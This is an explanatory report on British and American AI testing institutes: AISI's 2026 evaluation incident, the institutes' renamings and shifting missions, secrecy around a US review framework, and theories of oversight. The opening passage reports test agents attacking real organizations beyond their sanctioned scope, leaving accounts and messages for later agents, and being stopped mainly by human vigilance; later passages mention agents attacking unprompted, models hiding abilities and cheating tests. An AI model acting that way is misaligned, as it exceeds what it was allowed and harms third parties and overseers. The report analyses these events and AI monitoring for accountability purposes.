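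AISI had given the agents internet access to reproduce the conditions of a real attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. Some agents left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The agents did not break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. One member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

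AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It promised three changes:

- tighter controls on internet access, which staff would have to justify each time;
- monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test;
- a review of how it designs tests, including checks that the intended solution works.

On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. Some evaluations were still on hold, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) called the changes a first phase, with more security work to come. In August, AISI had also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behavior, and it was planning an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

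The pause lasted about eight weeks, long enough for OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic to release Mythos 5.1.

### What the incident shows about competence and candor

Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, criticized the experiment's lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice. But he agreed that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start.

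Martin's criticism seems right, and AISI has less excuse than a newcomer would, because it had released a toolkit for secure testing a year earlier and already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Its staff knew how to contain an agent but failed to reconsider an old exception when the models became more capable, which is a failure of management more than of technical skill.

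Developers with far more money made comparable mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Meta made a similar error. AISI at least knew that its agents were online. So the incident is poor evidence that AISI is less competent than the companies it tests, though a public monitor should probably meet a higher standard.

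AISI did better on candor. It published its account a week after discovering the problem, along with a 35-page technical report that set out five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It could hardly have kept the whole matter quiet, because some of the agents' activity was visible on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and one of their targets had already challenged them. But AISI also volunteered two facts that outsiders could not have known: it had misconfigured the task in some runs, and it had failed to revisit an old decision about risk.

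AISI was open only up to a point. Citizens learned a good deal from the written account, but they could not hear the people who wrote it answer questions. AISI declined to give Scientific American interviews, and the government did not make its staff available either. The incident report describes the behavior as exactly the kind AISI exists to uncover, which is generous, because AISI was testing something else.

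### Do the institutes need to match the developers?

Institutes may not need to match developers' expertise and resources to judge their models, just as a tax inspector can check a bank's accounts without being able to run the bank. They need enough skill to know what evidence to request, notice what is missing and repeat the most important tests. For example, the American center reran one of DeepSeek's own tests and added private ones on which the model did much worse.

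AISI has developed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, as one way to divide the work with developers. A developer might argue that its model cannot help a beginner make a weapon, and support this with test scores, a trial with human users and an account of its safeguards. The institute then looks for the weakest step, which takes experience but little computing power. For example, it might find that the human trial used an older version of the model, and ask for a new trial.

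Developers' own evidence needs this kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company describes a model as safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on tests, and the company admits that good tests are hard to build. An outside expert can ask whether a test measures the danger people care about.

Governments also know things that companies don't. A developer can measure whether its model explains a step in making a weapon, but an intelligence agency may know which steps real groups have failed at. AISI wrote in 2024 that tracing how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Access to this information could make a government's tests more relevant than a company's, even if the government's testers are less skilled at machine learning.

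Secrecy makes tests of AI models harder to check. An American executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking skills and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before trusted partners receive them. Testers sometimes get only five days. Classified knowledge can also improve the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the results are judged correctly. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch errors.

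Small institutes can make up for some of the expertise they lack by using software that others have built. AISI released Inspect, its free evaluation software, in 2024. Evaluators supply the tasks, choose which tools a model may use and set the scoring rules. Inspect then runs the attempts and records them. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests and, in June 2026, parts of the other software it uses for research. An institute that is still hiring, like Australia's, can start testing models without first building all of this itself.

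An error in shared software could affect results in several countries at once, making their agreement look more reassuring than it should. Evaluators also need good judgment, which software can't replace. AISI built the tools that many other evaluators rely on, yet in July it gave its agents more freedom than it could safely monitor.

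## What happens when a government changes an institute's purpose?

Even a skilled institute with early access to models is unlikely to find a danger that its government has told it not to investigate. In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed their institute and rewrote its aims, less than four months apart. Britain's AISI continued its work much as before. The American center has since been renamed again and has changed leaders repeatedly, and unnamed officials say the White House has supervised it more closely.

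### Britain's move from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said AISI's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They would keep studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control". Kyle also gave AISI new work. A criminal misuse team would join the Home Office in studying crimes such as the making of child sexual abuse images, and AISI would assess models' scientific abilities with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

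It was unclear how much of this was a change. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", but the release also ruled out a focus on bias. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

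That is hard to reconcile with the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the original plan. It listed four areas that early tests would probably cover, including "societal impacts", which covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy. At the launch, the government had also promised tests for "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, since the plan is weak evidence of the work they did, but he narrowed the mission that the public had been told about.

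In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supports people who develop remedies for bias and discrimination. That is useful, but it does not replace testing each new frontier model.

AISI's research since then mostly fits what Kyle said he was keeping. It has published a great deal on hacking and biology, and it still studies whether models themselves might misbehave, despite the word "security" in its new name. Its experiment on models that hide their abilities appeared ten months after the name change, and its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations appeared later.

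The work on persuasion is more surprising. The 2023 plan listed manipulation and persuasion alongside bias, under societal impacts, and Kyle mentioned neither in Munich. Yet AISI later published its large study of persuasion. The government therefore seems to have dropped bias and discrimination, but not everything else in that area. However, large studies take a long time, so some of this research probably began before February 2025. The research AISI starts now will be better evidence of its priorities.

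AISI has also been more open than Kyle led people to expect. He told it to test models from any country, but said the government could share the results only with allies and not discuss them in public. AISI has since published results for Chinese models from three companies.

Some critics objected more to AISI's new partners than to its new name. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group often critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. Kyle had described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what the models can do. But the same knowledge serves both purposes. For example, a test of how well a model finds flaws in software also shows how useful the model would be to Britain's own hackers, so the defense ministry might prefer to keep the result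 secret.

### The American institute becomes a center for innovation

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, announced about two weeks later that she was leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 February, amid fears of layoffs, neither the institute nor its parent agency, NIST, had a permanent leader.

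The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the change of purpose on 3 June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The promise was odd because the institute had never had the power to set binding standards for developers.

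The new mission was more specific than the speech. The center, now called CAISI, was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the foreign systems.

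The center was also to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If its testers found a serious flaw in an American model, foreign regulators could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules. Testing models well could therefore make it harder for the center to guard against foreign regulation.

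The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, changed much less. Trump wants people to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence, and he issued a presidential action to that effect in September. In November, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who had asked about AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The mission on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

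### Directors and supervisors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. He was out within days, and there are two accounts of why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official, also unnamed, thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the department asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

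Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. There can be good reasons not to let a company's former employee judge its models, but Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and neither account mentions an objection to that. If the Post is right, the center's remaining staff have probably noticed that a tester's career can depend on which companies the White House likes.

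The department's second choice was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters without giving a reason (Rozen, Shakil and Heavey, 2026, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November.

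Everything known about the White House's supervision of the center comes from anonymous officials. In October, Reuters relayed that a White House official had told The Information, a news website, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help run the center. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, according to the story on ABC News.

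These accounts support one another and come from people in different positions, so some shift toward the White House is likely. It is less certain whether the three officials have moved, or what "informally" means in practice. If Cairncross supervises the center, it answers in part to the official whose office asked American companies not to show AISI their new models.

The center may also have several supervisors who disagree. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which also relies largely on unnamed sources, described a clash in June between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not been urgent enough. Suppose one of them wants a quick test so banks can start using a model to find their own weaknesses, and the other wants a longer test before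 anyone outside the government gets it. Without a permanent director or a clear chain of command, the center's staff have no obvious way to settle the matter.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump gave other agencies the leading role in testing frontier models for hacking skill on 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. The process has four steps:

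1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with help from others, develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
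4. The government and the developers together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer gave its partners a month's head start, the government could see the model two months before ordinary customers did. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

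All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticized the order for what it still allows companies to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that dangerous models could go undetected if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that the order provides no new money.

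Participation may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. Constantin relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the government was deciding who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though the White House still called participation voluntary. Neither the order nor anything else the government has published so far defines a covered frontier model. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that the framework was ready, but officials gave no details.

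The order does not mention CAISI, as the center was then called. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, only a consulting role. Reuters reports that the center plays a part in the resulting framework, but the NSA's director makes the decisive judgment.

There are good reasons for this, since the NSA knows far more than a small standards office about how foreign hackers work, and it can keep secrets. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wrote to the White House in defense of the center's published research, also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the NSA and the center to work together. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that excels at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The NSA is therefore hardly a disinterested judge of such models, even if it is a well-informed one. Mitchell mentions an Axios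 report that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

### Which dangers are left without a tester?

The table compares the dangers in AISI's original plan with the missions that followed. "Not named" means only that the published mission doesn't mention the danger. The institute may still have looked at it.

| Danger | AISI's plan, 2023 | AISI since February 2025 | US center since June 2025 | Benchmark under Order 14409 |
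|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Not named, but studied | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped | Not named | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Not named | Not named | No |

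Bias is the clearest gap, and individuals can rarely detect it themselves. Banks that fear hackers can pay for their own tests, but rejected job applicants don't know there is anything to test. Suppose employers use a model to sort a million job applications, half of them from women, and the model lowers a woman's chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. About 5,000 women lose an interview, but each sees only her own rejection. A researcher comparing the outcomes would need around 13,500 applicants of each sex to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

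On the other hand, a test for bias doesn't require state secrets. University researchers can send a model thousands of identical applications under men's and women's names as soon as it goes on sale, and the developer can correct the model afterward. It's much harder for university researchers to check whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and a correction after release may come too late. If AISI can afford only one of the two kinds of test, it should probably choose weapons testing. But its budget has grown since the change of name, and a small team working on bias would use little of it.

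The American gap on loss of control is more worrying. In the summer of 2026, agents built on American models attacked real organizations without anyone telling them to. The center's mission does not explicitly cover that kind of danger, though the word "demonstrable" may now include it, since the incidents demonstrated the risk. The center's staff have also written about models that cheat in tests, and late in 2026 NIST listed new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But this guidance is advice for developers, and the public can't learn from it how a particular model behaves. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing it.

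### Why it was so easy

Neither government needed a vote to change its institute's purpose. Kyle announced his decision in Munich and informed Parliament ten days later. Lutnick announced his in a press release. The Biden administration had created the American institute inside the Commerce Department by executive decision, so the next administration could change its aims the same way. A 2024 Senate bill would have written the institute into law, but Congress did not pass it.

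The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why the founders of an agency might want more protection than this. People who win power can build the agency they want, but they know their opponents may soon be running it, a problem Moe called political uncertainty. To guard against it, founders write the agency's aims and procedures into law in great detail and limit what a later president can change. These rules also constrain friendly managers, so the founders knowingly make the agency worse at its job. If they need their opponents' votes to pass the law, the opponents will ask for features that weaken the agency further.

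A simple example with invented numbers shows the choice. Suppose a flexible institute does work worth 100 a year under a friendly government and 20 under a hostile one. An institute with legal protection does work worth 70 and 60. If friendly governments are in power for a share q of the time, the flexible institute is worth

100q + 20(1 − q)

a year on average, and the protected one is worth

70q + 60(1 − q).

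Flexibility and protection are equally good for founders when q, the share of time they expect their own side to govern, is 4/7, or about 57 percent. Founders who expect a larger share should choose flexibility, and those who expect a smaller share should choose protection.

The founders of both institutes chose flexibility, which was easy to defend in 2023. It let the institutes start work within months, when nobody knew enough about AI agents to write detailed rules for testing them. The White House's choice also fits Moe's argument that presidents prefer agencies they can direct. Legal protection would have been worth less in Britain because, as Moe and Michael Caldwell pointed out in 1994, a British government with a majority can repeal its predecessor's laws. But it would still have to defend the change in a parliamentary debate, which Kyle did not have to do.

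American federal agencies end more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of the 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 (85 percent) were still there fifty years later. But he compared only two dates, so he missed every agency that was both created and ended between them. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), followed all the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended. If new agencies appeared at a steady rate and all faced the same constant risk, that figure implies that about 4.5 percent ended each year and half were gone within 15 years. An agency would have roughly a one-in-six chance of ending during a presidential term.

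Lewis found that agencies were in more danger of being ended after power changed hands, so the risk was not really constant. In a study of 425 agencies, he and William Howell found that those created by executive action had less protection from presidential control than those created by Congress. The American AI institute had both disadvantages in January 2025. It survived, but a government that dislikes an agency can keep it and change what it does. The institute has had two new names and a new mission in three years. Lewis counted agencies that ended, so his survival figures probably understate how often an agency's purpose changes.

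### Political interference or democratic control?

Critics see the American changes as a warning that politics or industry will shape what the public hears. A month after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Some critics in the Associated Press story fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies. The Associated Press also quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes such posts will go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

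None of these critics cites a test result that officials falsified. But a government can usually avoid bad news without falsifying anything. It can leave a danger out of the institute's mission, as both governments have done with bias, or appoint a director who won't look for problems. Outsiders can sometimes catch a false result by repeating the test, but if the institute never runs the test, they have no result to check.

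Defenders can reply that somebody has to choose what an institute tests, and that voters can remove a minister but not a scientist. Kyle made a version of this argument when he said in Munich that AISI's staff were not politicians "nor should they be". The argument has some force when applied to bias, because people disagree about whether, for example, a model that screens loan applications should approve the same share of men and women or be equally accurate for both. An institute that picked one of these standards would be taking a political position. It could avoid that by measuring both and leaving the choice to others, so the argument supports limiting what AISI concludes about bias better than it supports banning AISI from studying it.

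Some defenders doubt that much changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American announcement in June 2025 as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. That view was reasonable for about a year, as the center kept its agreements with developers, added three more and completed dozens of evaluations. It became harder to believe in the summer of 2026, when the center lost its director and the NSA's director got the power to decide which models need the closest scrutiny.

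Others expect the center to benefit from being closer to the president, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this some support. Four months after Kyle tied AISI to national security, the government promised it several years of funding, and it added to that sum in 2026. Nobody knows whether ministers would have paid as much if the institute had kept "safety" in its name, but the change clearly did not stop them from funding it. In the United States, the money had not yet arrived in November 2026, about a month after the move to the White House was first reported.

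## Who watches the institutes?

Voters can remove a minister who misdirects an institute only if they find out. Somebody has to check the institute, but citizens have no more reason to do this than to check OpenAI or Google. Even a cheap audit of AISI's tests would cost a household far more than its own share of the benefit. The government could pay an auditor, but then someone would have to check the auditor.

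### Hurwicz's way out of the regress

The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. If every guard needs another guard, enforcing any rule would take an infinite number of guards, so enforcement seems impossible.

The main obstacle is trust, because however many layers of checking a government pays for, nobody checks the people in the top one. Money is a smaller obstacle. If each layer cost a tenth as much as the one below it, an endless series of layers would add less than £7 million a year to AISI's £60 million.

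Hurwicz answered that the guards can watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Elections can close the circle in a similar way. AISI checks developers, ministers and MPs check AISI, and voters, whom AISI is supposed to protect, can vote out the ministers and MPs.

This kind of oversight doesn't require selfless people. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting, which led to arrests and helped the officials' careers. Hurwicz also believed in what he called intervenors, people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to stop it in others.

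But as Hurwicz noted, the circle works only if being watched makes the guards behave honestly. Each guard has to see what the next one is doing and be able to act on it, and the guards must not agree to share what they are guarding. A tester at the American center who wants the public to know about a dangerous model has the ethics of an intervenor but lacks the power to act as one if the White House has forbidden publication.

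Voters are also a weak check on the institutes, because an election settles hundreds of questions at once. AI was a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The briefing does not list the testing of new models among their themes, though the election result will affect who can question the institutes.

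In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honor, Myerson (2009) proposed a version of the theory that allows for focal points, the outcomes people settle on because they expect others to do the same. If officials expect nobody to object when they withhold a report, they have less reason to publish it, and outsiders who have never seen such reports may not notice that one is missing.

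### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In a police patrol, legislators look for problems themselves by inspecting a sample of the agency's work through hearings, visits and studies. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups the means to inspect the agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does.

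McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms raised by outsiders to patrols of its own. Patrols take legislators' time, mostly to review agency work that nobody objects to, and still miss most violations. With alarms, outsiders do much of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping people who care about the result. A Congress that holds few hearings about an agency may therefore be supervising it quite well.

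A simple calculation shows how much alarms depend on publication. Suppose an institute completes 40 evaluations and one of them contains a serious mistake. A committee that examines two at random has a 5 percent chance of picking the bad one. If the institute publishes all 40, and each of 20 outside experts has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one does is

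1 − 0.9²⁰,

or about 88 percent. If the institute publishes ten evaluations chosen at random, the chance falls to 22 percent. If it publishes none, the chance is zero, however many experts would have been willing to look.

Secrecy also means that a legislature relying on complaints will hear mostly from developers. A developer that thinks an institute has treated its model too harshly knows what the testers found and has reason to protest. If the institute is too lenient, the people at risk don't know that there was anything to find. This kind of oversight did work for AISI's own incident in July 2026, but in that case the agents had left traces on a public website.

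### The official overseers

The institutes have plenty of official overseers, but most can see only part of the work.

| Overseer | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and the White House | Everything, including secret results | May want to hide bad news |
| Legislative committees | Published work, testimony, papers they can obtain | Secret material, and in the US the minority party's lack of subpoenas |
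| National auditors | Accounts and internal records | Do not decide whether a policy's aims are right |
| US inspectors general | Records of their own departments | None covers the White House |
| People who request information | Records that no exemption covers | Security and commercial exemptions |
| Courts | Evidence in a case, sometimes in private | Need a lawsuit and a legal question |

Ministers have done the most to oversee the institutes. They set the institutes' aims and have rewritten them, and a British minister helped AISI regain access to American models in October 2026. But voters also need other overseers, partly to watch ministers, who may themselves be keeping a finding secret.

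Legislative committees have mostly asked questions. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee, concerned by suggestions that AISI couldn't get hold of some models, called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access. The committee had to rely on suggestions because it couldn't see all of AISI's work. In December 2023, within weeks of the American institute's announcement, leaders of both parties on the US House Science Committee wrote to NIST, worried that it would give research money to outside groups without being open enough about how it chose them.

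Congress can also use money and legislation. In April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) urged the Appropriations Committee to prioritize funding for NIST. On 25 June, the Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could also specify what the center must report. In January, the National Taxpayers Union (2026), an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, warned that federal capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules for governing it. The group saw a broader AI law as the way for Congress to create lasting reporting duties.

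Auditors could investigate the institutes in much more depth than committees usually do. Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether AISI spends its money well, because AISI is part of a government department, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of government policy. It could therefore assess whether AISI's biology tests were good value, but not whether ministers were wrong to drop bias from AISI's work. The Government Accountability Office does similar work for Congress. Neither appears to have published a study of how well an institute tests models, and the National Audit Office's main 2024 report on AI covered how departments use it.

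An inspector general works inside an American department, investigates waste and misconduct there, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the center's records, but it too has apparently published nothing about the quality of the center's tests. If officials move from the center to the White House, that inspector will have no authority over their new work. The NSA has its own inspector general, but the head of the Pentagon can stop its investigations to protect vital national security interests. Inspectors general have also become less secure in their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them.

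Anyone can ask AISI for its records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. This is one benefit of its being part of a government department, since Parliament exempted another research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, from the act. AISI can refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial interests, but the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and a tribunal. British courts can also review whether a department has acted lawfully, but AISI gives advice and makes few binding decisions, so claimants have little to challenge. The most important test of information requests and court review has come in the United States.

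### How the American reports stopped

On 1 May 2026 the American center published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Less than six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. According to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who ordered the halt, and reports that it would last until the administration had put its executive order of 2 June into effect.

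Senator Budd objected on 26 June. He argued that public findings help outside researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

The center still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, so the halt was not total. Trump's AI Action Plan had also told the center to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, cited press reports that the center had stopped publishing those results.

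Khanna wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked the center's reports and why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September. The Associated Press story on ABC News dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, though Budd had raised the matter in June.

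By early November, the center was still not publishing its research. Khanna could ask for an explanation but could not demand one, because the majority party controls subpoenas in the House. In an August letter about a different White House program, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that, as the minority, they could not compel the program's director to testify.

### The framework nobody outside could read

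The administration was also writing rules for its new reviews of models before release. Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked about the rules on 3 August, after the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using the models, and the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The senators asked what standards the government used to restrict a model, which laws allowed it to do so, and what the center's role was. They also asked whether a company could appeal and whether independent experts could help design the tests.

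By then, an official had described the framework as finished, but it remained secret. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on 7 August that many details of the process were confidential. The same day, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the US Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group acted because it believed the executive branch was choosing which companies could release models and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

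A week later, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn from them only that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four things:

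- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse;
- documents naming the "trusted partners" that get models early;
- records of the legal authority for all this.

On 30 October the government replied that it would release none of the 30 AI framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the records, which came to 60 pages.

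| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

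The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions applied.

The public knows the framework's title, date and length, but not its contents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what is unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. The last question matters to AISI. The White House dropped its objection to AISI's access in October, but outsiders cannot tell without the text whether the framework would let the White House object again.

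### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This warning deserves to be taken seriously. A hostile state could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking skills which model to steal and which weaknesses to exploit before anyone repairs them. Leaked test questions would spoil the tests. Thieves could use a list of companies that hold an unreleased model to choose their targets. Companies may also tell the government less if they expect rivals to read what they disclose.

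These reasons cover some records much better than others. The names of trusted partners are sensitive, and so are the test questions. It is harder to see why the rule that decides which models need a review must be secret from the public, since the companies have to know it to follow it. The index's stated reason for withholding the record on legal authority is the confidentiality of presidential communications and legal advice, not a security risk. A president can have good reasons to keep a lawyer's draft private, but the government could name the laws it relies on without releasing the draft.

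The security argument also does little to explain the missing results on Chinese propaganda, since a report that a chatbot repeats the Communist Party's line on Taiwan doesn't help anyone break into a computer. And the United States cannot keep rivals from learning anything about what its models can do by silencing one center, because AISI went on publishing findings about American models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while the center was silent.

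In August the five senators had suggested a workable compromise, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. The public could then read the standards and the legal basis, while members of Congress with the right clearance could check the rest. The government may win in court on many of the records, since American judges usually defer to the executive on classified material. That would settle whether the secrecy is lawful, but citizens still could not judge the reviews.

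Congress may soon be able to press the center harder, because Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees from January 2027. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas, and to ask how the center's mission has changed since its two renamings and whether staff and leadership changes have affected its independence. A subpoena doesn't guarantee an answer, because a president can claim executive privilege and defend the claim in court for a long time.

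### When would a monitor hide a finding?

An institute free of political control might still go easy on a developer because of what the developer can do for it. Jean Tirole modeled this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), and he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the idea to regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

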